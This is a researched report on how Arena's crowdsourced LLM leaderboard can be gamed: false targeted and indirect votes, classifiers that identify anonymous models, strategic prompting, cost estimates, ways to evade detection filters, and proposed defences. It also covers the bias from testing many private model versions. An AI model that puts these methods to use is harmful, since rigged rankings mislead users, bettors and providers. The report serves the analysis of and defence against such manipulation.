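By this rule, a 10-point gain takes about 570 false votes for a model with 20,000 votes, but only 70 for LLaMA 13B, which has 2,443. Huang and colleagues found that models near the bottom needed about 30% as many false votes as models near the top. A model with many votes is also harder to push down. Moving GPT-4o from third place to fourth took 3,125 votes against it, more than four times as many as moving Gemini into first.

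### Voting in other models' battles

Targeted voting wastes more than 98% of the cheater's prompts. In indirect voting, the cheater also votes in battles between other models, choosing whichever result helps the target. This works because the leaderboard estimates all the models' scores together.

Suppose a leaderboard has three models, A, B and C, and each pair has 100 votes. A and B split their votes 50 to 50, A beat C 60 to 40, and B beat C 62 to 38. A cheater who wants A to come first adds ten false votes for C over B. The table shows the fitted scores, with the average set at 1500.

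| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1524 | 1523 |
| B | 1528 | 1515 |
| C | 1448 | 1462 |

A takes first place without receiving any new votes. Its score barely changes, but B's falls by about 14 points. Ten false votes for A over B would have put A about 18 points ahead instead of 9, so each indirect vote had roughly 60% of the effect of a direct one. But on a large site, the cheater gets far more chances to cast indirect votes.

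The ten votes also raised C by 14 points. This didn't affect A's rank because C was far behind, but if C had been just below A, it would have overtaken A. A cheater therefore has to choose which models to raise as well as which to lower.

Min and colleagues tested two ways of making that choice in their full strategy, which they call "omnipresent rigging". The first uses the complete record of past votes. In each battle, it compares a win for either model, a tie and an abstention, and picks the option that most improves the target's score relative to the model one place above. The second uses only the published scores. It estimates how each possible vote would change them and picks the one that most improves the target's predicted chances against the two models in the battle. This usually means voting against the model whose score is closer to the target's.

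They ran both versions of indirect voting on about 1.5 million real votes, for six models that started in 92nd place on average. With 20,000 manipulated votes, the models gained about 4 places from targeted voting, averaged over four variants that differ in what the cheater does when the target is absent. They gained about 10 from either version of indirect voting, so access to the full voting record made almost no difference.

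| Manipulated votes, as Min and colleagues count them | Places gained by targeted voting (abstaining otherwise) | Places gained by indirect voting |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 21 to 22 |

These figures are for a cheater who always knows which two models are in a battle. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in 10% of battles, indirect voting gained 8 places instead of 10, and when they hid them in half of battles, it gained 4 to 6. Their classifier identified the right model 79% of the time, so if its errors were independent, it would get both models right in about 62% of battles. The test closest to that rate hid the identities in 40% of battles, and in it indirect voting gained 5 or 6 places and the best targeted variants gained 3 or 4.

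Votes from other users mattered less. Adding 100,000 honest votes alongside the false ones lowered the target by about one place. Spread over 129 models, those votes gave each model about 1,550 more, compared with an existing average of roughly 24,000. Indirect voting raised the target 5 or 6 places even when the target never appeared in a battle, while targeted voting had no effect in that case.

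In a more realistic trial, Min and colleagues used a real classifier on a small leaderboard with 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The version of the attack that used the full voting record raised the target models 5 places on average, and the version that used only the published scores raised them 3. Targeted voting raised them fewer than 2, even though the simulation assumed it could identify models perfectly. Adjusting the ranking for answer length did not stop the manipulation, and one of the four target models, Vicuna-7B, gained more places than on the unadjusted list.

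### Why the counts seem to disagree

Min and colleagues write in their abstract that only "hundreds" of new votes can improve a model's ranking, but the smallest number in their detailed results is 5,000, which moved a model up 5 places. A few hundred votes might move a mid-ranked model up one place if the next model is very close, but they would not produce the large gains in the paper's tables.

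When Min and colleagues repeated the 20,000-vote experiment on 22 well-known models, indirect voting gained only about 2 places on average, and none of the three they tested from the top five rose more than one place. Some models further down gained more, such as an older GPT-4 version that rose from 12th to 5th. The 10-place average comes from weaker models, whose makers had much less to gain from a better rank. These results don't support the stronger version of the claim that other researchers give in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), which describes a few hundred votes as enough to change the top rankings significantly.

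The two research groups also count differently. Min and colleagues use "votes" for what Huang and colleagues call interactions. The 20,000 in the table above should therefore be compared with Huang's 45,000 prompts for moving a model from second place to first, not with the 696 votes those prompts produced.

Targeted voting gains far more places per vote cast. In 20,000 battles on a site with 129 models, the target appears about 310 times, so targeted voting gained 5 places with roughly 310 votes, while indirect voting gained 10 with nearly 20,000. Indirect voting is better for a cheater limited mainly by the number of prompts. Targeted voting is better if votes are riskier or more expensive than prompts, although abstaining from almost every battle is itself suspicious.

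### Simpler rules and better-chosen votes

Min and colleagues' version of indirect voting requires the cheater to recognise every model, but Fleisig and colleagues found a rule that requires recognising only the target. The cheater votes for the target when it is in the battle and otherwise votes for the worse of the two models, which the cheater can often identify by reading the answers.

Researchers tested the rule on about 100,000 real Arena votes covering 55 models, adding at most 10,000 false ones. The rule lifted models by up to 15 places, and 15 models could reach the top five. Working out the best vote in every battle lifted models by up to 20 places, but only eight could reach the top five. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes under either method. Models already in second to fourth place were harder to move.

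Voting for the worse of two models narrows the gap between their scores by taking points from the stronger one and giving them to the weaker one. This probably helps a target near the top, because most of the models that gain points are still too far behind to overtake it. A target near the bottom is more likely to be overtaken, since the weak models gaining points are ranked close to it.

A cheater who chooses which models to compare can need far fewer votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues calculated how much each possible vote would affect the ranking and added the most effective ones first. On 57,477 Arena votes covering 64 models, nine added votes changed the leader. But visitors to a live site can't choose the pair. If all nine votes had to be between the same two models, and the site drew every pair equally often, the cheater would need about 18,000 battles to get them.

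The result also depended on how close the leaders were. In three of the seven datasets, including one for image understanding and one for web development, adding votes equal to 5% of the total did not change the leader. In a more realistic test, the cheater saw pairs of models one after another and could vote for either model, call a tie or skip the pair. Moving a model into or out of a chosen part of the ranking took about 74 actions on average, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method.

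Careful selection makes such small numbers possible. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* reports that removing the right 0.003% of votes can change a ranking. It also cites an analysis in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Careless voters are therefore a much smaller threat per vote than people who want a particular result.

### A known weakness of the Borda count

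Fleisig and colleagues trace these problems to the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank all the candidates. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. Earlier research had shown that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many people's preferences implicitly produces the same kind of ranking. Both methods reward a candidate for beating an average opponent.

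In the three-model example, each pair started with the same number of votes, so the scores ranked the models by total wins (112 for B, 110 for A and 78 for C), as a Borda count would. When the vote counts are uneven, as they always are on Arena, the fit corrects for the strength of each model's opponents, and the ranking only approximately matches the Borda count.

A well-known flaw of the Borda count is that voters can hurt their favorite's strongest rival by ranking it below a candidate they think is worse. Suppose a voter prefers A, thinks B is its strongest rival and considers C hopeless. An honest ballot of A, B, C gives B one point, while a ballot of A, C, B gives it none. A false vote for C over B on Arena also lowers B's score. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research documenting tactical voting there. Unlike a voter in an election,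 who has only one ballot, a visitor to a leaderboard can vote thousands of times unless the site prevents it.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A cheater can also raise a model's score without casting false votes. In strategic prompting, the cheater asks only the kinds of questions the target is good at, then votes honestly for the better answer. If the target is unusually good at Hungarian, many Hungarian prompts will raise its overall score. The cheater doesn't need to recognise any model, and the votes look genuine because they are honest.

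Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and simulated adding up to 10,000 copies of real battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with added Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Models began to move with as few as 500 added prompts. Selecting prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics, instead of language, produced gains of up to 14 places, and a site would find those prompts harder to detect than a sudden increase in Croatian ones.

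The experiment probably exaggerates the gains. A language needed only 20 battles to qualify, and with about 40 languages to choose from, a model's best language will often be one where it got lucky. Suppose a model would normally win half of its Hungarian battles but happened to win 14 of the first 20. Copying those battles 500 times treats 70% as its true win rate. A real cheater would have to collect new votes, and the model would win only about half of them. The results fit this explanation, because models tended to gain more places when they had fewer battles in their best language. The method should still work when a model has a large, real advantage, such as being the only one that handles a rare language well.

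As a remedy, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 votes are on Hungarian prompts. A cheater who added 10,000 more would raise Hungarian's share from 1% to 10%. If 40 languages were weighted equally, its share would stay at 2.5% however many votes the cheater added.

Equal weights would make false votes in rare languages very powerful. A language with only 20 votes would still get 2.5% of the total weight, so each of those votes would count as much as 125 ordinary ones. Fixing each group's weight at its usual share of honest traffic seems safer. It would also stop the flood, and it would keep the ranking closer to what people ask. Neither approach would help much if the cheater found a kind of prompt that the site's groups didn't separate.

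Fleisig and colleagues also propose a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which similar prompts and answers share their influence, so each additional example adds less. They present it as a theoretical idea and did not test it. Comparing every prompt with all the others could take a lot of computation on a site with millions of votes.

### How much this applies to Arena today

Arena's main text leaderboard is much larger than the ones in these simulations, with 9.2 million votes on 22 November 2026. To test the effect of size, Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, resampling votes to enlarge it, and manipulated 10% of the total each time. The largest gain from false votes stayed about the same, so the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. They expect their results to apply to Arena's leaderboards with around 100,000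 votes, such as those for code and search at the time, and expect the text leaderboard to require more false votes.

Scaling up Huang's figure this way turns 696 votes for first place into about 3,900, which is probably too high for a recent model. In the scaling test, each model's votes grew in proportion to the total, but Arena has also grown by adding models. The simulated leaderboard had 129 models and the current one has 427, so the average number of votes per model has risen only from about 26,000 to 43,000. New models usually have fewer than that, and the target's own vote count matters most for targeted voting.

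On 22 November, the leader on Arena was 7 points ahead of the runner-up. By the rough rule above, a runner-up with 20,000 votes would need about 400 false votes to draw level, and one with 4,000 would need about 80. Gaining a place takes even fewer false votes further down the table. In the autumn table, 5 extra points would have lifted the model in 50th place past about fifteen others. If that model had 20,000 votes, it would need around 290 false votes to gain those points. This agrees with Fleisig and colleagues' finding that false votes worked best for models with many competitors just above them.

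Small leaderboards offer almost no protection against false votes. In December 2025, one of Arena's smaller text leaderboards had 52,096 votes for 178 models. The leader scored 1503 from 179 votes, and the runner-up scored 1502 from 425. One or two false votes could have closed that gap. Honest votes could have reversed the order just as easily, since the leader's margin of error was 47 points.

The number of prompts is harder to estimate because Arena doesn't show all models equally often. Collecting 400 votes for one target would take about 85,000 battles if Arena drew equally from all 427 models, but many old models no longer appear. It would take 20,000 battles with 100 models in rotation, and only about 2,000 for a new model that wrote one answer in ten, as the two Yi models did in 2024. An attacker could therefore avoid most of the battles by voting while the target is new.

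Indirect voting probably becomes harder as the whole leaderboard grows, because it works by moving many other models, each with its own record of votes. In Min and colleagues' simulation, 20,000 manipulated votes were about 1.3% of the total. The same share of today's total would be about 120,000 votes.

A false lead also fades as honest votes arrive. If 400 false votes give a model with 20,000 votes a 7-point boost, another 20,000 honest votes will roughly halve the boost. This matters less to a trader than to a provider that wants to advertise the lead for months. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from converted chats, which it says meaningfully increased the daily total, so false leads now fade faster.

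Arena has changed its calculation since it released the data for these simulations, and now gives extra weight to rare kinds of battles. A false vote in a rare pairing could therefore count for more than the rough rule predicts, but none of these simulations tested this.

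## What false votes would cost, and how defences raise the price

Once an attacker knows how many prompts and votes an attack takes, they can estimate its price. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues add up three costs:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the classifier

N is the number of actions in the attack. An action is a prompt or a vote, depending on which the site restricts. The site allows m actions per account, so the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. The classifier is the program that recognises the target model's answers, and the attacker pays for it once.

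On a site with no defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action is nearly free, so the classifier accounts for almost all of the cost. Huang and colleagues put it at no more than $440. Fifty answers of 512 tokens cost about 13 cents from the most expensive commercial model they tested and about 5 cents from an open-weight model. Sampling ten commercial and twenty open-weight models therefore costs about $2.20 per question, and they used 200 questions. Arena was probably never that cheap to manipulate, because it has always had some protection, such as bot detection.

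The formula covers a single attack. Castle's blog post *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that an attacker can reuse the same accounts and software. Castle sells bot detection, so it benefits if the threat seems serious, but the arithmetic is sound. If $10,000 of preparation serves five attacks, each one has to earn back only $2,000.

### Logins, rate limits and CAPTCHAs

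Requiring visitors to log in raises the price of an account. Huang and colleagues consider it the most effective way to do so, because the site can require a separate email address, social media profile or phone number for each account. Honest visitors usually have one of these already, so they pay nothing extra. But people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. They might not ask about an illness or a debt from a named account, for example, and the ranking would then reflect a narrower range of questions.

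A login does little if one account can vote without limit, so it works best with a rate limit, which lowers m. The table below uses the 45,000 prompts that moved a model from second place to first in simulation. The last two columns show the account price at which the trader and the provider in the earlier examples would break even, ignoring all other costs.

| Actions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Break-even price, trader expecting $8,000 | Break-even price, provider expecting $250,000 |
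|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | $178 | $5,556 |
| 100 | 450 | $18 | $556 |
| 10 | 4,500 | $1.78 | $56 |

Huang and colleagues give no price for an account, so it is unclear which of these limits would be strict enough. But making a limit ten times as strict has the same effect as making accounts ten times as expensive, and a site can control its limits more easily than the price of accounts.

One proposal is to base the limit per account on honest users' behaviour, for example by setting it at the median number of queries, which would be very strict. In the accompanying dataset, 477,322 users cast 1,670,250 votes, an average of 3.5 each, and the median is probably lower because a few people vote a great deal. With a limit of three actions, the attack would need 15,000 accounts, but the site would also lose many votes from its most active honest visitors.

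Most rate limits reset, so an attacker who can wait needs fewer accounts. If each account can take 100 actions a day, 45,000 actions require 450 accounts in one day but only 15 over 30 days. A provider could wait that long. A trader with a deadline could also start early, but honest votes would dilute the false ones in the meantime. Min and colleagues expect daily limits per internet address to be effective against targeted voting, because raising a model by even one place can take more than 10,000 interactions.

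A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, makes automated actions more expensive. Services that solve CAPTCHAs automatically usually charge for each one, according to Huang and colleagues, though they don't say how much. Each cent charged adds $450 to the 45,000-prompt attack if the site requires a CAPTCHA for every prompt, but only about $7 if it requires one for every vote, because a targeted attacker votes so rarely. Guarding the prompts is therefore much more effective, but it also annoys honest visitors who only want an answer. Even if only votes had required a CAPTCHA, at ten seconds each, visitors would have spent about 25,700 hours on puzzles for the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard.

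### Refusing repeated prompts

A site can also reject repeated prompts or give their votes less weight. An attacker using Huang and colleagues' method, with a separate classifier for each question, then has to pay $2.20 per battle.

| Move in the simulation | Interactions | Cost at $2.20 each | Cost if the counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 18,000 | $39,600 | $118,800 |
| 2nd to 1st | 45,000 | $99,000 | $297,000 |
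| 3rd to 1st | 110,000 | $242,000 | $726,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 206,000 | $453,200 | $1,359,600 |

The last column adjusts for Arena's growth, assuming that the cost rises in proportion to total votes. Fleisig and colleagues put its text leaderboard at over 5 million votes, about three times as many as in the simulation. By 22 November 2026 it had 5.5 times as many as in the simulation, and scaling by that factor gives about $548,000 for the move from second to first and $2.5 million for the move from fifth to first. As with the vote counts, this scaling probably overstates the cost for a recent model.

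The $2.20 figure also overstates the cost for many attackers. It covers 50 answers from each of 30 models, enough to build a classifier for any of them. But Huang and colleagues trained each classifier on only 50 answers from the target model and 50 from a mixture of other models. An attacker with a single target could buy those 100 answers for about 26 cents, even at the highest price in their estimate.

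Min and colleagues' classifier removes most of the remaining cost because it also works on prompts outside its training data, so using a new prompt costs the attacker almost nothing. When they repeated their attack on a small simulated leaderboard with new prompts and no retraining, it still raised the target models' ranks. The attack also worked after they added five models that the classifier had not been trained on.

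Training such a classifier is cheap. Min and colleagues needed 4,000 answers from each of 25 models and a few hours on two high-end graphics processors. At Huang and colleagues' highest price, those answers would cost about $256, and answers from all 129 models in the simulations would cost about $1,300. The table compares the methods for the same 45,000 prompts.

| How the attacker recognises the target | Cost per new prompt | Total |
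|---|---|---|
| New classifier, 50 answers from each of 30 models | $2.20 | $99,000 |
| New classifier, 50 answers from the target and 50 from others | $0.26 | about $11,500 |
| One classifier for all prompts, trained on 129 models | almost nothing | about $1,300 |
| The provider's own records of its model's answers | almost nothing | almost nothing |

The third method is less accurate than the others, and nobody has tested it on that many models. It was right 79% of the time with 25 models, while the figure of 45,000 prompts is based on a detector that is right 95% of the time. The attacker would need more prompts, waste more votes, and have to retrain the classifier as new models arrived. But even if the training cost and the number of prompts both doubled, the total would still be far below $99,000.

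The last row matters most for a provider promoting its own model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that refusing repeated prompts may not work if the model has a watermark that the attacker can read. It may also fail against a provider that logs its model's answers. This defence mainly affects outsiders, who have less to gain from a better rank.

Refusing repeated prompts also excludes honest votes, because many people ask the same things. When Arena removed only very common prompts in 2025, it lost around a tenth of its votes. A rule against all repeats would probably remove more, and the remaining prompts would be less typical of everyday use.

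An attacker can also save money by voting when the site is showing the target model more often. The 400 or so false votes that a runner-up needed to catch Arena's leader in November would cost about $44,000 at $2.20 per prompt if 100 models were in rotation. If the target gave one answer out of ten, the attacker would need only 2,000 battles, which would cost $4,400, or about $500 with the 26-cent classifiers. Arena reserves the right to show new and leading models more often in the April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. This gives important models a reliable score sooner, but it also makes their scores cheaper to manipulate.

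### Paid voters

All of these defences work better against programs than against people. Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop an attacker with enough money, who could hire many people to vote. Each hired voter would have a real account, solve the CAPTCHAs and stay within the rate limit.

Hiring people to cast false votes might not cost much. If a battle takes a minute and a voter earns $15 an hour, 45,000 battles take 750 hours and cost $11,250. For a new model that the site shows often, 2,000 battles would take about 33 hours and cost $500. The wage and the time are assumptions, and a voter who has to write an original prompt and wait for two long answers could easily need several minutes.

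The voters would also have to recognise the target model. They could use a classifier, or they could learn the model's habits by practising on the site, which reveals the models' names after every vote. Castle tried this informally by asking, in several wordings, for the best way to win on Polymarket. Google's models tended to open with the word "Winning", while Anthropic's structured their answers quite differently. A few similar prompts are weak evidence of how well this would work in general, but the test cost almost nothing, and an attacker can skip any battle where they are unsure which model is answering.

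Keeping the attack secret would be harder than paying for it. If each person voted in 20 battles, the larger attack would need 2,250 people, and any of them could tell a journalist or Arena. That risk would probably deter a well-known provider more than a trader. A small group of employees would be less likely to reveal it, but each would leave a longer voting record for the site to examine.

### Finding false votes in the data

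A site can also look for cheaters after they have voted. Huang and colleagues propose testing whether a user's votes look like those of an honest user. The site first estimates from past votes how likely an honest user is to vote for each model. It multiplies these probabilities over all the votes a user has cast to get a likelihood, L, and calculates

T = −2 ln L

A higher T means a more unusual record. The site then simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and checks how many have a T at least as high. If fewer than 1% do, it flags the real user.

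This test catches cheaters faster when the models are further apart in strength. Suppose honest users prefer the stronger of two models 70% of the time, while a cheater picks at random whenever the target is absent. A simple version of the test, which counts only how often the user picks the stronger model, would flag a typical cheater after about 30 votes. But Arena's leader should beat the twentieth model only about 56% of the time. At that rate, the test would need more than 400 votes to tell random choices from honest ones.

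In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the full test could identify cheaters who voted at random in battles without the target model. But cheaters could easily evade it by following the public ranking in those battles, which made their votes look normal.

Min and colleagues found the same weakness in indirect voting. The test detected cheaters who used the full voting record to choose the best vote in every battle. When those cheaters cast about 20% of their votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20%, and they lost less than 15% of their gain in rank. The version of indirect voting that uses only the published scores was hard to detect even without this precaution.

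With a threshold of 1%, the test would also flag up to 1% of typical honest users by chance, or about 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the dataset. People with unusual tastes would be more likely to be flagged, and a site that measures preferences should be reluctant to discard theirs. Asking flagged users to log in or solve a CAPTCHA seems better than deleting their votes.

Huang and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the published scores to catch cheaters who follow the public ranking. The site keeps the true scores, so it can calculate whether a user's votes better fit the true ranking or the altered one. Honest users have no reason to follow the altered one. More noise exposed more of the cheaters, but it also moved models further from their correct ranks.

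Adding a small amount of noise to the published scores would not help much to detect an imitator. If the noise puts two equally good models 20 points apart, an imitator who copies the published win rates favours one of them 53% of the time instead of 50%. The simple test would need about 1,600 votes on such pairs to detect the difference. But even a 5-point error could move a model by about fifteen places in the crowded middle of Arena's table. The noise could also change who wins a bet on the ranking.

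A site that publishes its votes also has trouble keeping the true scores secret, because anyone can use the votes to recalculate them. In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Arena promises only part of the data in its April 2026 policy, but it still presents outside audits as a reason to trust the ranking, and secret scores would make those audits impossible.

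**Suspending repetitive voters.** Min and colleagues tested a simpler rule against cheaters who abstain whenever the target is absent. If a user made the same choice in 100 battles in a row, counting abstention as a choice, the site ignored that user's next 200 votes. This removed 80% of the gain in rank. Even this lenient rule works because each model appears in only about 1.6% of battles. After any appearance of the target, a cheater has roughly a one in five chance of abstaining in all of the next 100 battles.

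This rule probably does honest users very little harm, although Min and colleagues did not measure this. Hardly anyone would honestly prefer the answer on the left 100 times in a row. Many visitors may read answers without voting, but they have no votes to lose. However, a cheater can avoid the rule by choosing at random in the other battles.

**Discarding improbable votes.** Suspensions are less useful when a cheater has many accounts, so Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes. Their filter discards a win for the weaker model if the stronger model's chance of winning, based on existing scores, was above a set threshold. The table shows how many places the target still gained at three thresholds.

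| Discard upsets when the favourite's chance was above | Targeted voting (abstaining otherwise) | Indirect voting, full voting record | Indirect voting, published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Even with the strictest filter, indirect voting produced gains of 6 to 7 places. The filter would be less effective at the top of Arena, because it discards votes only when one model has at least a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. Only 55 points separated first place from fiftieth in the autumn table, so the filter would not have discarded any votes between the top fifty models.

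However, the strictest filter would discard many honest votes between models that are further apart. With a gap of 200 points, honest voters should still prefer the weaker model in about 24% of battles. The filter would discard all of those votes and keep the stronger model's wins, so the weaker model would appear to lose every time, which would exaggerate the gap. Min and colleagues report no figure for the effect on honest voters, but the harm seems to outweigh the benefit.

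Limiting how many battles people can view without voting seems more promising. Fleisig and colleagues recommend it because targeted voting depends on skipping almost every battle. A cheater could respond by voting in every battle, but the extra votes would take time and give the site more evidence. The limit would burden honest visitors who use battles mainly to get two free answers. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest looking for users whose votes always help the same model, and requiring a verified login so that one person can't easily pose as many. They concede that cheating would still be hard to detect if a group shared the work or if each person falsified only some votes.

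### What Arena does now

The most detailed public account of Arena's defences dates from January 2025 and comes from Huang and colleagues, who included members of Arena's team. The site already had Cloudflare's bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding Google's reCAPTCHA and a login. Huang and colleagues had reported the weakness they found to Arena in August 2024, and Min and colleagues reported theirs in September.

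Arena has since become less open about vote security. In its older policy, LMArena named Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many users, as a particular concern and said it planned to add statistical methods and an optional login. The April 2026 policy has no section on vote security. A leaderboard has good reasons to keep the details of its detection system private, but outsiders cannot estimate the current price of an attack without them.

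Arena says it still has rate limits, and that a visitor who reaches one can only wait for it to reset. In August 2026, the company was testing a daily allowance of credits to replace its separate limits for different models and modes. The allowance would not have restricted false votes on the main leaderboards, because Arena exempted battles in its text and coding sections. The exemption makes sense for a company that needs votes, and Arena uses its FAQ to invite people to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Battles could still have a separate limit that Arena doesn't publish.

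Arena's filters for common prompts and identity questions stop the crudest methods, but they don't stop someone who writes original prompts and recognises models by their style. Neither the FAQ nor the April policy states whether votes cast without an account count, and the answer greatly affects the first term of the cost formula.

### Known cases of vote fraud

There is no confirmed case of anyone moving a model on Arena with false votes. In January 2025, Arena's team said in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

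An anonymous forum user claimed to have cast votes with a script and profited from bets on Arena's ranking, but this remains unconfirmed. Readers put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena's team replied that a simple script would not be enough and that cheaters might not notice when the site discarded their votes. Some readers pointed out that the team did not say it had blocked these particular votes. A profit would not prove that the votes had worked, because the bets could have paid off by luck.

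A case from the music industry shows how such a scheme could work. In June 2026, the song "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd jumped to first place on Spotify's daily US chart. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi had given Todd about a 2.5% chance of a number one that month. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the bets using the original chart. Castle estimates that people who bet on the song could have made around 20 times their stake. There is no public proof that a trader bought the streams, and no evidence that Todd was involved.

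Spotify's defences found the false streams, but too late to affect the bets. The same could happen on Arena, where some contracts settle on a single reading of the table. A filter that takes two days to detect false votes would protect a provider's customers, who see the ranking for months, but not the people on the other side of a bet that settles in an hour.

Prediction markets could fix part of this problem themselves. Castle suggests that they delay payment while the source of their data checks for fraud, decide in advance what happens if the source corrects its figures, and keep each market small compared with the estimated cost of an attack. These measures reduce the attacker's gain rather than raise the cost of an attack, and they don't inconvenience Arena's honest voters. A delay of a few days seems especially useful, because a false lead would have to survive both Arena's filters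 and new honest votes.

Documented fraud in betting on online rankings still seems rare. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) describes confirmed cases as few but warns that music charts are especially vulnerable because false streams are cheap. But false votes in general are common. Castle cites a July 2026 statement by Reddit that its systems were cancelling nearly two million fake votes a day. Someone has probably tried the same on a site whose rankings decide bets and appear in advertisements.

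The lack of confirmed cases on Arena is some evidence against large, careless attacks. Arena should easily find thousands of votes from a few accounts, all for one model, and a weak model that suddenly reached the top would attract attention. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against careful attacks. If five people each tried a careful attack, and Arena had a 20% chance of catching each of them, similar to the detection accuracy Min and colleagues measured after adding normal votes, there would be a 33% chance that it caught nobody.

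Recalculating the ranking would show outsiders whether Arena had counted the votes correctly, but not whether the votes were genuine, because a false vote looks the same as a real one in the total. Arena has better data, including when each user voted and which battles they skipped, but it has a commercial reason not to disclose a successful attack.

A controlled test would be more informative than the absence of known cases. Arena could let independent researchers cast false votes on the live site, record those votes and remove them before publishing the scores. The share of false votes that its filters caught and the amount the researchers spent would show what an attack currently costs. Fleisig and colleagues also call for tests on live rankings, which they did not run themselves for ethical reasons.

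## Testing many versions in private and publishing the best

A provider can raise its score without false votes by testing several versions of a model on Arena under code names and releasing the one that scores highest. Arena's rules allow this. The chosen version may be the best of the group, but every score has a margin of error, and a provider that picks the highest score tends to pick one that was raised by chance. The published score is therefore too high on average.

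### Why the highest score is misleading

Imagine that a provider tests N equally good versions, each with a true score of μ. Each measured score misses μ by a random error with a standard error of σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected value of the highest score is

E(highest score) = μ + σ × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

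m(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

In this formula, φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The formula covers every way one draw can land at x while the other N − 1 fall below it.

On Arena's scale, the standard error σ for a version with n votes is about 347/√n points, so it takes about 1,200 votes to reach a standard error of 10 points. The table shows how many points the highest score would gain from luck alone.

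| Equal versions tested | m(N) | False gain with 1,200 votes each | False gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

The first few versions tested add the most to the published score. Testing ten versions instead of one adds 15 points, while testing 50 instead of 27 adds only two or three.

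Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the expected maximum of two or more independent scores from the same distribution is above that distribution's average, unless the scores don't vary. The distribution doesn't have to be a bell curve. If F(x) is the chance that one score is at most x, the chance that all N are at most x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the highest score tends to be larger than a single one.

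A weaker provider can overtake a stronger one by testing more versions. If provider A's versions are all 10 points worse than provider B's model, but A tests ten of them and B tests one, A's best score will be about 5 points higher than B's on average.

### Luck and real improvement

Developers vary the training data and settings between versions of a model, so some versions are usually better than others. Testing helps the provider find the better ones, and the part of the score gain that comes from their higher quality lasts.

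If the versions' true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, the average gain from picking the highest score splits into two parts:

real gain = m(N) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

false gain = m(N) × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

For 27 versions with a standard error of 10 points, this gives:

| Spread of true scores (τ) | Gain in measured score | Real part | False part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
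| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The more the versions differ in quality, the less of the best version's gain in score comes from luck. Arena's team distinguishes luck from real gains in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help a provider choose its best model. That seems right, but a "real" gain here means only that Arena's voters prefer the version, which may not be more useful to anyone else. A provider that tests only one version also misses the real gain, so the ranking partly reflects how much each company tested.

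### How new votes remove the luck

The false gain comes from the votes the provider used to make its choice. Votes cast after that choice have no reason to favour the chosen version beyond its true quality. If the version had n votes in testing and k new ones since, and Arena counts them all equally, then

remaining false gain ≈ initial false gain × n / (n + k)

A 20-point false gain based on 1,200 test votes falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and 2 points after 10,800. If Arena dropped the test votes and used only new ones, the expected false gain would be zero immediately, although the score would have a wide margin of error at first.

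In practice, Arena has counted test votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the company used to list models tested this way once they had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing. A model can still enter the leaderboard with votes from its time under a code name, and Arena's policy doesn't specify whether it later removes those votes.

Arena could easily recalculate a model's score using only votes cast after a chosen date. In July 2026, it did this for Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards, counting only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason, so this may have had nothing to do with private testing.

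The new votes help correct a lucky score only while the model stays in battles. Once Arena retires the model, the votes stop, and any luck left in its score stays there.

### How many versions companies test

Singh and colleagues combined data from several sources, covering about two million battles, 243 public models and 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on Arena, so both they and Arena had a stake in the result. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some providers were testing several versions in private.

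The datasets Arena released left out private battles, so the researchers had to find the hidden models themselves. Between January and March 2025, their script entered about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total, and asked each model who it was and who had trained it. Arena's filter for identity questions should have kept these battles out of the ranking, and as a further precaution the script voted only for ties.

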